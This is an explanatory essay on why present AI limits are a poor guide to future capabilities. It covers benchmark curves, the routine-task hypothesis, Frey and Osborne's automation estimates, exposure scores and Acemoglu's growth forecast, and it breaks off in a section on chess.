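# Static and dynamic assessment of AI capabilities: why present limits are a poor guide to future ones

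## Two ways to judge what machines will do

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) rest on one of two kinds of judgement. A static assessment of what machines will do is based on what they can and cannot do now. A dynamic assessment is based on how fast and why their abilities are changing, or on how difficult the task is. Economists, officials, investors and AI researchers make both, often without saying which, and the two can lead to very different forecasts about the same machine at the same time.

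*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI agents, which are programs that carry out long pieces of work on a computer by themselves, on 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. In October 2025, the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Thirteen months later, the leading model managed 41.3%, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's announcement of its newest models. Anyone who had used the first result to plan for 2026 would have expected machines to be able to do almost none of this work.

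The researchers were careful to limit their claim to the present. They wrote that current systems were far from able to do such projects unaided, which was true. They also scored the agents against one another, and newer models generally beat older ones. The paper therefore contained a static fact and the beginnings of a dynamic one, but most of the attention naturally went to the headline percentage.

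Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, divides the methods differently. He groups together all extrapolation, whether from present abilities or from the speed at which they have changed, and contrasts it with reasoning from first principles about how hard a task is. Such reasoning considers how much computing the human brain uses for the task, how much training data exists, and the resources needed to tell a system whether it has done well. He finds that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the pace of progress on tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but that it works poorly for tasks AI cannot do at all, because there is no trend to extend. Measured rates of progress and difficulty estimates are both dynamic, since each gives a reason to expect next year's machines to differ from this year's. But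 they can disagree with each other as well as with an assessment of present abilities, and being dynamic does not by itself make either one reliable.

### Tasks, jobs, capabilities and use

Much of the disagreement about what AI will do arises because people mean different things by "do". A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as a logo, a floor plan or a set of reconciled accounts. A job is a bundle of tasks. A system's capability is what it can do when people use it well, and its use in the economy is what people and firms actually have it do.

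Success at individual tasks does not show that an AI can do a whole job. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking with the client or working in a team, and they point out that an AI with a perfect score on their index might still do worse than people at those projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them held the top places on Epoch's capability index, a single score estimated from many tests.

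A capability also differs from the result of any one test. In the freelance study, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a graphical desktop. Both runs used the same model with different tools, though the gap is only about two projects and could be due to chance. Researchers use the term elicitation for everything that helps bring out what a model can do, including the tools, prompting, computing budget and repeated attempts. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it.

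Use is an even less direct measure of capability. Chess programs have been stronger than any grandmaster for decades, yet people still pay to watch grandmasters. A robot that folds laundry perfectly well will go unsold if it costs more than the person who folds it now. Statistics on use, such as the Economic Index report that Anthropic (2026) published in March from a week of conversations with its Claude models, record what people chose to ask for. They are valuable to economists, but price, law, habit and ignorance can all keep people from using a capability that exists. If hardly anyone in an occupation uses AI, it may be useless for their work, or they may not have tried the latest version.

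These distinctions affect what we can claim in a forecast. "AI will be able to draw up the floor plan" is about a capability and can be tested on floor plans. "AI will replace architects" is about jobs and use, so it can turn out false even if the first forecast comes true. People make the reverse mistake just as often, when they see that architects are still at work and take this as evidence that the machines cannot draw.

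### Turing on what machines will never do

The British mathematician Alan Turing described the static way of judging machines when the world had only a handful of digital computers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) discussed objections to the idea that a machine could think. In those he grouped under "Arguments from Various Disabilities", the speaker grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insists that nobody will ever make one do X. The examples of X he collected from the conversation of his day included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, and doing something really new.

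Turing observed that people seldom offered any support for such statements, and he thought they came from induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. They are ugly, each serves one narrow purpose and is useless for a slightly different one, and none shows much variety of behaviour. The person concludes, mostly without noticing, that machines must be like that. A burnt child learns to avoid fire in the same way, but Turing objected that the sceptics' sample was too small. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

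Induction of this sort works well when the thing sampled stays the same. A manufacturer who tests two hundred light bulbs from a batch can predict much about the rest, because one production line made them all. The English child goes wrong because of having met people from only one country. Machines present a further difficulty, because the ones that matter to the forecast do not exist yet and engineers are trying to build them differently. Even a thorough study of the machines of 1950 could not have included one from 2026.

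Turing also traced many of the apparent limits of machines to their very small storage capacity. He thought that criticising machines for too little variety in behaviour was just another way of saying that they had too little storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare. His remark was the beginning of a dynamic assessment, rather than just a debating point, because he named a cause of the limits that engineers were already removing.

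Turing made a related point about Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything." Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing the machines she knew about and left open whether others could learn. Her evidence gave her no reason to believe that the Engine could originate anything, but it did not show that the Engine couldn't. Turing noted that with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, the Engine could have imitated any other digital machine. A list of what machines cannot do does not distinguish between abilities that nobody has found in them and abilities shown to be absent.

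Some claims that machines will never do something are correct. Turing himself had proved that for any digital computer, even one with unlimited memory, there are yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or not at all. His proof covers all such computers, including those nobody has built. (He added that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits.) The problem is with claims that sound like theorems but rest on experience with existing machines, and almost nothing on Turing's list of things people said machines could never do came with a proof.

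A test of what a model can do now is a sound basis for predicting what that same model will do later. If a firm sees a fixed version of GPT-5 botch floor plans in October, it can expect the same model with the same tools to botch them in November, and it would be foolish to buy the model for that purpose. But the test doesn't support the same prediction about "AI", because developers keep replacing the models that the word refers to.

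Sometimes developers replace a system with a different kind of system. Erdil reproduces a table from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng on what AI could do at the time. The table does not include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important by 2025. In 2016 the field mostly built supervised learners, systems that learn from labelled examples to predict the label of a new one. Even a reader of the table who allowed for a lot of improvement would have expected better predictors of labels, rather than the general language models that came next.

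### How steady progress can look like no progress

Even when the machines improve at a constant pace, the share of tasks they complete does not. A simple formula shows why. Let *a* stand for a system's ability and *d* for the difficulty of a task, both on the same scale, and let the chance of success be

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d))).

This is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched-out S. Examiners have long used it to relate a pupil's ability to the chance of a right answer. The chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the system succeeds half the time, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by about 2.7.

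Suppose that ability starts five units below the difficulty of some task and rises by exactly one unit a year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Success rate | Gain on the year before, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% | |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| 2 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 3 | −2 | 12% | 7.2 |
| 4 | −1 | 27% | 15.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 23.1 |
| 6 | +1 | 73% | 23.1 |
| 7 | +2 | 88% | 15.0 |

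Improvement is barely visible in the first two years. An evaluator with a hundred tasks of this difficulty would have about an even chance of recording no successes in year 0, and about a one-in-six chance in year 1. Someone who noticed the improvement by year 2 and extended the latest gain in a straight line would predict that a 50% success rate was about fifteen years away, when it is actually three years away. The middle years look like a breakthrough to people who had stopped paying attention, although the underlying progress has continued at the same rate. As the success rate nears 100%, the same constant improvement looks like a slowdown, which is one way a test becomes less able to distinguish between good systems.

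In March 2025, Erdil wrote that there was no good benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) for remote work, and that the systems of the time would do very badly on one if it existed. A linear extrapolation from those scores might put success decades or even centuries away. He called this an unreasonable way to make projections, because benchmark scores had repeatedly failed to move in straight lines. The Remote Labor Index appeared that October with its 2.5% result, and the following year went much as he would have expected.

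The relative scores in the freelance study use the same mathematics as the formula above. Mazeika and colleagues used Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one that judges prefer the leader's work. One unit of ability in the formula is therefore worth about 174 Elo points. The weakest agent scored 411 and the strongest 509, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. On the headline measure, those two agents differed by only about four projects out of 240, but their ratings imply that judges would prefer the stronger agent's work nearly two times in three. A measure that gives credit for coming closer to success can show progress while the number of finished projects is still near zero.

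One can also use the formula in reverse to convert published success rates into units of ability. The success rate was 2.5% in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026, and *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports a result of 15.8% in between. The rise from 15.8% to 41.3% is nearly twice as large in percentage points as the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, but it is smaller in units of ability, about 1.3 against 2.0. The conversion is rough, because the formula describes a single difficulty and a collection of projects contains easy and hard ones. Some of the first rise also came from better elicitation, since the Center for AI Safety had given the newer models better tools and a second program to criticise their drafts. Even so, the apparent acceleration in the raw scores may not reflect any acceleration in ability.

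The curve does not justify optimism about every failing machine. A system can score zero whether it is six units short of the task or sixty. If it improves by one unit a year, it is on the verge of visible success in the first case, but in the second it will not succeed within anyone's working life. A forecaster therefore needs evidence of the distance besides the score, such as partial credit or an estimate of difficulty.

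A single number also can't describe a model's ability. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi singles out the Remote Labor Index as a test on which Anthropic's November model made a large and important gain. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, the same model scored 67.6%, against 66.4% for the company's earlier Opus 5.5. Those scores are well within the steep part of the curve, where a general rise in ability should have been obvious. The model had evidently improved a great deal at some kinds of work and very little at others. This unevenness, which researchers call jaggedness, limits how far a forecaster can apply the rate of progress on one task to another.

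The "one unit a year" in the example is also an assumption, and in real forecasts the rate comes from experience. Someone who projects a trend is still doing induction, but from past improvements instead of past machines, and the projection likewise holds only if whatever produced those improvements continues. Erdil gives the example of the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2012 asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in twenty years. Hanson projected their answers forward and estimated that getting there would take a century or more. This was a dynamic assessment, and it depended on the next decades resembling the previous two.

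Static assessments draw on lists of tasks machines supposedly cannot do, claims that some human advantage is permanent, observed failures, and benchmark scores from a single date. Dynamic assessments draw on trends in measures such as the length of the tasks a system can complete, and on estimates of how difficult a task is in itself. Lists of tasks are the natural place to start, since Turing was already answering one in 1950.

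## Lists of tasks that machines supposedly cannot do

The people Turing argued with seldom gave a reason for saying that no machine would ever do X. Economists later argued that some tasks were beyond computers because a computer follows instructions, and nobody can write instructions for something that people do without knowing how they do it. They used this argument to sort work into tasks that computers would take over and tasks that would stay with people. It was a much better argument than any Turing had collected, and it explained a good deal about the labour market of the late twentieth century, but within about ten years it began to fail as a guide to what machines would do next.

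### Routine tasks and Polanyi's paradox

The argument comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). Firms and industries that bought computers also employed more graduates, and economists had come to call this "skill-biased technical change". Autor and colleagues objected that the phrase named the correlation without explaining it, and asked what computers do that makes educated workers more useful.

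They began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a portrait of Jacquard in silk. Modern computers, they argued, still share two traits with the loom. Both carry out stored instructions that specify in advance what to do in every contingency, and both work on symbols, such as holes in a card or binary numbers. The great change was that the real cost of computing had fallen more than a trillionfold. Finding out which human work computers could do therefore meant asking which work a programmer could write down in full.

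Autor and colleagues called such tasks routine, meaning that explicit rules cover all of the work, not that it is dull. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine in this sense, and so is most bookkeeping.

For the remaining tasks, Autor and colleagues turned to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." A good driver cannot explain driving well enough for a listener to drive from the explanation alone. Much of what adults do without effort, including reading a scrawled cheque, relies on this kind of knowledge, which is called tacit. Autor and colleagues classed a task as non-routine if nobody understood its rules well enough to put them into code. If computers need explicit rules, and people cannot supply them for these tasks, then computers cannot do the tasks. Autor later named this obstacle Polanyi's paradox.

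The three economists sorted work into four groups and predicted what computers would do to each.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing and communicating | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace workers. | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing people. Computers make workers more productive. |
| Manual work | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace workers. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect. |

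The good news for doctors and lawyers comes from their model of production, in which output Q is

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β.

Here R is routine labour, N is non-routine labour, C is the stock of computers, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers add directly to routine labour, so the wage for routine work must fall with the price of computers. An extra unit of non-routine labour raises output by β((R + C)/N)^(1−β), which grows as firms buy more computers. If β is one half, quadrupling the total routine input doubles the value of an extra hour of non-routine work. The model never counts computers as non-routine labour, so in it they cannot do work such as making a diagnosis, however cheap or powerful they become.

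Autor and colleagues tested these ideas on American data from 1960 to 1998, matching official descriptions of occupations to census and survey records. On a scale where the average worker of 1960 scored 50 for every kind of task, the average by 1998 had risen to 62 for non-routine interactive tasks, such as managing and persuading, and fallen to 44 for routine cognitive ones. The shifts were biggest in industries that computerised quickly, though the link was weak in the 1960s, before computers had spread. The model could account for 60% of the estimated rise in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. These results are good evidence about machines that run on explicit instructions, but little evidence about programs that learn, because firms hardly used any during those years.

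The economists knew this and wrote that non-routine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and that the need for explicit instructions was a binding constraint "at present". In a footnote, they described neural networks, programs that learn to recognise patterns, as a technology still under development that had played little part in the computer revolution.

Economists later dropped this qualification. In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, Susskind (2017) distinguishes a weak reading of the hypothesis, that computers are better at routine tasks than at non-routine ones, from a strong reading, that they cannot do non-routine tasks at all. Economists used both, often in the same paper, but their models mostly relied on the strong one. The production function above shows how this happens, since it does not allow for the possibility that machines will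 later do non-routine tasks. By 2016 and 2017 the World Bank, the White House and the International Monetary Fund were all using the framework to think about the future of work.

### What happened to the tasks on the list

Economists kept adding tasks to the non-routine column, and Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, checked whether machines had since begun to do them. Legal writing and medical diagnosis had been in the column from the start. By 2018 most major law firms used document automation, and Stanford researchers had built a program that could tell from a picture whether a skin blemish was cancerous as accurately as dermatologists could. In 2013 Autor and the economist David Dorn gave taking orders and waiting tables as examples. Later that year two American restaurant chains, Chili's and Applebee's, announced that they were installing 100,000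 tablets on which customers could order and pay. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, gave the example of identifying a bird's species from a fleeting glimpse, and an app for identifying birds came out the same year. Software could also read handwriting, and the first rudimentary driverless cars had appeared two years after the original paper.

Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. A restaurant tablet does not do a waiter's job, since customers enter their own orders and someone still has to bring the food. The bird app worked from still photographs rather than glimpses of moving birds. Document automation in 2018 mostly assembled standard text, which a defender of the hypothesis could fairly call the routine part of legal writing. Autor and colleagues had allowed for such cases in 2003, noting that cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work without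 being able to verify a signature or make polite conversation.

The skin-cancer program is much harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Dermatologists cannot fully state how they recognise a melanoma, and no programmer wrote down the rules for them, yet the program matched their performance on the very task the hypothesis had singled out. So the argument behind the list was flawed, as well as the list itself.

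### Human rules or machine rules?

*Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) describes two ways in which engineers automate tasks whose rules nobody knows. One is to simplify the surroundings until the task needs hardly any judgement, which works around Polanyi's paradox without resolving it. Robots fit windscreens on a car assembly line, where every car arrives in the same position, but repair firms send a technician to replace a broken one. In warehouses that use robots from Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, the robots carry whole shelves to human workers, who pick out the goods by hand.

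The other way is machine learning, which Autor explains with the problem of recognising a chair. A programmer might define a chair as an object with legs, a seat and a back. But some chairs have no legs and some have no back, and if the programmer relaxes the definition to include them, tables qualify too. Any schoolchild can recognise a chair without being able to say exactly how. With machine learning, engineers collect many labelled pictures, and the program works out statistically which features go with the label "chair". In Autor's view, such programs infer the rules that people apply but cannot state. If he is right, the 2003 hypothesis needs only a small correction, which is that diagnosis was more routine than it looked because a machine could infer the doctor's unstated rules.

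Autor doubted that this would go very far. A chair is something made for sitting on, he argued, so a program that compares shapes might mistake a traffic cone for one. IBM's Watson, while beating the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had named Toronto in answer to a question about American cities. He also noted that the software, hardware and data were all improving rapidly, so these systems should be seen as prototypes. But he based his conclusion, that the obstacles to automating judgement and common sense "remain immense", on how well the prototypes worked in 2014, without accounting for the rapid improvement he had described.

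Susskind thinks the repair is mistaken. He argues that learning systems often do a task by rules that are nothing like the ones people follow, whether tacit or explicit. The skin-cancer program searched for patterns across 129,450 past cases. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played move 37 of the second game on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Expert players had long considered such moves bad, but AlphaGo won the game, and professionals revised their ideas. People's inability to explain how they do a task was an obstacle only while machines had to copy them.

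The best evidence for choosing between these explanations is AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. The original had trained on 30 million moves by human experts. AlphaGo Zero learned from three days of games against itself, so it had no human play from which to infer anybody's tacit rules. Further evidence comes from 2023, when an amateur, with help from a computer, convincingly beat a leading Go program by using tactics that were absent from its training. Frey and Osborne, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, link the loss to the program's poor grasp of groups of stones, a concept that human players rely on and that the program should have had if it had recovered their rules.

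The skin-cancer case gives Susskind less support than he suggests. He is right that there is no reason to think the program's rules must resemble a dermatologist's, but he does not show that they differ, and he notes that the rules of such systems are hard to inspect. A program that learns from labelled cases fits Autor's account, and so does machine translation, which engineers trained and scored against the work of human translators. Language models probably do some of both, since they learn from vast amounts of human writing and then from feedback on their own answers.

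The disagreement affects what to expect next. If machines can only recover human rules, they need plenty of examples of people doing the task, and they will have trouble getting much better than those people. If they can find rules of their own, as they clearly did in Go, they mainly need some way to tell success from failure, and human skill does not limit how good they can get. On either account, it hardly matters whether people can explain how they do a task, which was the test Autor and colleagues used to sort tasks across the whole economy. In 2016 Andrew Ng proposed a rule of thumb that nearly reverses that test, because it picks out the snap judgements that people find hardest to explain. As Susskind quotes him, AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought, "either now or in the future".

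Susskind replaces "routine" with "routinisable". A task is routinisable if someone can compose a routine that lets a machine perform it, whether or not the routine resembles what a person does. The older hypothesis then becomes the special case in which machines have to follow human rules. This correction sensibly removes a bad reason for ruling tasks out, but it gives forecasters little help in predicting which tasks machines will learn to do, or when. Usually the only proof that a task is routinisable is a machine that does it. Susskind accepts that the set of such tasks changes over time, and he expects it to grow.

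### The bottlenecks of 2013

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne noticed the problem with the routine-task hypothesis early. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they pointed out that driving and reading handwriting had gone from non-routine to automatable in only ten years. They concluded that computers could now take on any non-routine task with enough data, except those held back by three "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation (finding and handling irregular objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence, and social intelligence, which covers negotiation, persuasion and care. They thought computers were unlikely to replace people in such work "over the next decade or two".

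Erdil quotes their earlier statement that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for each contingency, and he treats it as a prediction that deep learning refuted. They did write this, but it gives an incomplete picture of what they believed. A few pages later they describe learning systems moving into medicine, law and finance, and they expect algorithms that learn from large collections of code to eventually become better than human programmers, which few economists were saying in 2013.

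Frey and Osborne were mistaken in their reasons for two of the bottlenecks. They wrote that the main obstacle to creative machines was that people would have to state their creative values clearly enough to encode them in a program. They also wrote that chat programs failed to pass for human largely because someone would have to supply them with common sense, much of which is hard to articulate. Both reasons restate Polanyi's paradox. Frey and Osborne had accepted that a machine could learn to read handwriting from examples without anyone writing down the rules, but they did not expect it to learn in the same way what makes a joke funny or a letter persuasive.

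Their case for the third bottleneck was different and has held up better. It rested on mechanical problems, which do not depend on whether anyone can put a skill into words. Robots dropped things and could not recover from the mistake, their hands lacked the softness and touch of human hands, and solutions that worked once tended to fail over thousands of slightly different repetitions.

To estimate how these bottlenecks affect jobs, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, based on whether "state of the art" equipment could do all of an occupation's tasks, given enough data. Frey and Osborne then trained an algorithm to predict these labels from nine measures of attributes such as dexterity, originality and persuasion, taken from O\*NET, the American government's database of occupations. The algorithm gave each of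 702 occupations a "probability of computerisation". They estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk.

The algorithm calculates its probabilities with the same logistic curve that relates ability to success on a test, but time is not one of the variables. A score of 0.9 means that an occupation had much in common with those that experts in 2013 thought machines could already do, not that it had a 90% chance of automation by some year. The best-known forecast in this literature therefore used an algorithm to extend a 2013 assessment of machine capabilities to more jobs. Its period of a decade or two was a separate guess about how long the bottlenecks would hold.

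According to a London School of Economics summary (LSE, 2013), Frey and Osborne's low-risk group included most occupations in management, education, healthcare, the arts and the media, and engineers and scientists were relatively safe because their work takes so much creative intelligence. House cleaners were also safe because they have to handle so many kinds of household object. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated the machines when they rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low-risk. OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, although they warned that it might be repeating answers from its training data. They had also said in 2013 that making a subtle joke would require a rich database and a way to benchmark the results, and they now wrote that both existed.

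They then drew up a new list of what would stay with people. It included relationships that depend on meeting in person, since language models have no bodies, and radical originality, because no recombination of impressionist paintings would have produced Marcel Duchamp's urinal. They also suspected that language models were already near their upper limit, because developers were running short of text to train on and GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. That suspicion now looks wrong, given the gains that agents built on later language models have made on the Remote Labor Index.

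The Oxford Martin School reported at the time that Frey expected the 2013 bottlenecks to go on limiting automation "in the absence of major breakthroughs". This condition is reasonable, but it makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong, because whenever a machine gets past a bottleneck, one can say that a breakthrough must have happened. Anyone planning around the forecast needs to know how likely a breakthrough is, and they cannot learn that from a description of the bottleneck.

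Many of Frey and Osborne's readers erred in the other direction, taking the 47% as a prediction of mass unemployment. Verso Books' *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?* notes that no such catastrophe had arrived by 2020. But the figure described what machines could in principle do, so employment statistics from 2020 are a poor test of it.

### Describing the newest machine and calling it AI

Each of these lists fitted the computers of its day. After 2012 the most successful systems were supervised learners, and descriptions of AI changed to match. Ng's one-second rule and his 2016 table both date from this period. The rule suits a program that labels pictures. It covers only quick tasks, which it puts within reach, and leaves slower ones open. But it is easy to misread it as meaning that anything needing an hour's thought is beyond machines, which would have ruled out essays, computer programs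 and proofs.

In the same years, economists described AI systems as "prediction machines", after a book of that title. On this view, a new technology lowers the price of something. Computers made arithmetic cheap, and machine learning would make prediction cheap, so firms would use much more of it, and in surprising new ways. Erdil considers this the same error, because its proponents expected future AI to be a better version of the supervised learners of the mid-2010s. Developers then moved to training on unlabelled text and images, and the resulting systems could write and draw.

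"Prediction machine" has held up surprisingly well as a description of the mechanism, since a language model does work by predicting the next word. But people who heard "prediction" thought of work that already went by that name, such as predicting credit risk or the failure of machine parts. Very few saw that a program good enough at predicting the next word of a legal brief would be able to draft one. Even a correct account of how a machine works can mislead forecasters if they consider only the uses already found for it.

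Erdil warned in 2025 that "generative AI" was becoming the next frame of this kind, and that it led people to expect cheaper and better versions of existing chatbots and image generators.

### Exposure scores

Most economists have since stopped dividing tasks into possible and impossible ones and now use exposure scores, which estimate how much of a job's work a given technology could do or speed up. Researchers usually rate each task or skill in O\*NET and add up the ratings for each occupation.

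These studies get their ratings in very different ways, as a review by Epoch AI explains. Felten and colleagues linked progress on AI benchmarks to the human abilities that each occupation requires. Webb looked for overlaps between the wording of AI patents and descriptions of tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had people score work activities on 23 questions about their suitability for machine learning. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues asked both human raters and GPT-4 whether a system like ChatGPT could at least halve the time a task takes, and the humans and GPT-4 largely agreed.

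The scores themselves agree much less. Epoch AI compared them occupation by occupation and found that, in the closest pair of AI-specific scores, one explained only 8% of the variation in the other. The remaining pairs showed no correlation. Mathematicians are among the most exposed workers in one study, while statisticians are among the least automatable in another. Even studies that use the same ratings can disagree. Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's ratings of occupations but allowed for differences in the tasks that people with the same job title do. They found that 9% of jobs across OECD countries were at high risk, whereas Frey and Osborne had found 47% in the United States.

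Even so, the scores evidently measure something about the technology of their time. Firms whose work was more exposed to AI later advertised more jobs for AI specialists and fewer in the exposed roles. This held under three different scores, though less firmly for one. Two of the scores that predate modern language models are also consistent with later case studies of how those models affected customer support, programming and consulting. But most of the scores carry no dates, and they become outdated as the technology improves. Of the methods Epoch AI reviewed, only surveys of AI researchers provide estimates of when a task will become automatable.

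### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used exposure scores to forecast that AI would add less than 1% to the economy over ten years. People who think the excitement about AI is overdone now routinely cite this forecast. Erdil sets out the calculation in steps.

1. About 20% of American work, measured by wages, is exposed to language models, according to Eloundou and colleagues.
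2. Only 23% of exposed tasks would be worth automating at current costs. This figure comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision.
3. Multiplying the two gives the share of work that AI will actually affect: 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%.
4. On those tasks AI saves about 30% of the labour cost. Labour makes up about half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 15%.
5. Across the whole economy, then, the saving is 0.046 × 0.15, or about 0.7%.

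Erdil calculates the last step slightly differently. If a task costs 15% less, the same money buys 1/0.85 = 1.176 times as much, a gain of 17.6%, and 4.6% of that is about 0.8%. Either way, the gain is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

Erdil accepts the arithmetic and calls the result a reasonable estimate for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better" (LLMs are large language models). He objects that the first number describes the systems of 2023, yet the calculation holds it fixed for ten years. He argues that in that time AI should learn to do many tasks that it could not do when the raters made their assessments. He points to the jump in mathematical ability when developers began letting models reason at length before answering, which nobody could have predicted from an exposure score made the year before.

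In a survey that Epoch AI describes, people at three AI conferences in 2018 thought, on the whole, that machines could already do about 20% of human tasks and would be able to do about 60% ten years later. Individual answers for the later date ranged from 10% to 100%, so the 60% is only an illustration. To show how much freezing the share matters, the table puts the 60% into Acemoglu's calculation and then changes the other inputs as well.

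| What changes | Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Saving on each task | Saving across the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| More tasks exposed | 60% | 23% | 15% | 2.1% |
| AI also gets cheaper | 60% | 60% | 15% | 5.4% |
| AI also does most of each task | 60% | 60% | 40% | 14.4% |

Tripling the exposed share triples the answer, but the answer stays small. Erdil's objection is correct, and it applies more widely than he says, because the other two inputs matter just as much and also reflect conditions at one point in time. The 23% depends on what it cost to build and run vision systems at the time of the study. The 30% saving on labour describes people who work with an assistant, and it would be far too low for a system that does the whole task by itself. If the 15% total saving never changed, AI could take on every task in the economy and still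 cut costs by no more than 15%.

Acemoglu thought even his own figure might be too high, because early measurements of the savings from AI came from tasks that are easy to learn and have clear standards of success. He expected some later gains to come from harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success for a machine to learn from. This is a dynamic argument, because it concerns the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and it deserves more attention than the figure itself. The Remote Labor Index provides some evidence against it. Its freelance projects have no answer key, and human judges decide whether a floor plan or an animation would satisfy a client, but agents still improved quickly.

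The economic forecast could still be right. The ten years it covers run to 2034, and firms can be slow to adopt even a technology that works. If the gain is below 1%, slow adoption could be the whole reason, and the estimate of what machines can do might still have been much too low.

Another criticism of exposure scores is that a job does not shrink neatly as machines take over its tasks. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, argues against treating a job as a checklist and crossing off the exposed tasks, because the remaining tasks may expand or new ones may take the place of those lost. Frey and Osborne use the lamplighter to make the opposite point. Nobody built a robot to carry a ladder and climb lampposts, so a count of automatable tasks would have shown the lamplighter's job to be safe right up to the arrival of electric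 light. An exposure score can therefore be too high or too low for a job, even when every task is rated correctly.

### Models in which the boundary moves

Economists have also changed their theory. In newer models no task is closed to machines in principle. The modeller lines up all the tasks in the economy and says how productive machines and people are at each. Let *m* be the amount of a task that a machine gets through in an hour and *h* the amount that a person does. If an hour of the machine costs *r* and an hour of labour costs *w*, the firm uses the machine whenever

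r/m < w/h,

that is, whenever the machine does the task more cheaply. If labour costs $30 an hour and the machine $3, the machine gets the work as soon as it is more than a tenth as productive as the person. Better machines raise *m* and cheaper ones lower *r*, and either change moves the boundary between machine work and human work. The strong reading of the 2003 hypothesis amounts to setting *m* at zero for every non-routine task and keeping it there, so that no fall in price could ever make a difference.

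Susskind calls the movement of this boundary task encroachment. He expects machines to gradually take on more of what people do, in an unpredictable order, and he thinks economists should assume this instead of looking for a permanent limit on what machines can do. Many economists now make this assumption. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, give automation a central role in recent changes in the labour market, alongside the appearance of new tasks for people. A model of this kind can even describe a world in which machines are better than people at everything, although comparative advantage might still leave people with paid work.

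Task encroachment is a better assumption than a fixed list, but it gives only the direction of change, not the speed or order, which forecasters most need to know. Expecting encroachment to continue is also an induction from the past, though it has a much better record than assuming a fixed list. The models leave the boundary, *m*, unspecified, so economists fill it in with exposure scores, which are based on the machines available when the scores were made. A theory with a movable boundary can therefore still produce a static forecast. Acemoglu helped develop these models, and his estimate fits within one, but it holds *m* fixed for ten years.

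## Human advantages once thought permanent

Economists based their lists on a theory of how computers work. Other writers picked skills that humans perform so well, and understand so little, that machines seemed to have no way of catching up. Chess was the favourite example for much of the twentieth century, followed by Go, driving and research mathematics. Chess also led to the fallback claim that a person working with a machine would always beat a machine alone.

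### Chess

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus judged the chess programs of the time to be very weak. A ten-year-old beginner had beaten one whose designers included Herbert Simon, who had forecast a computer world champion within a decade. Dreyfus argued that programs could only play by "counting out", or working through possible moves and replies one at a time. A master starts by "zeroing in". He sees the position as a whole and notices the part that matters before he calculates anything. Dreyfus did not believe that programmers could reduce this to rules, and Susskind places him among the early writers who held something like Polanyi's paradox.

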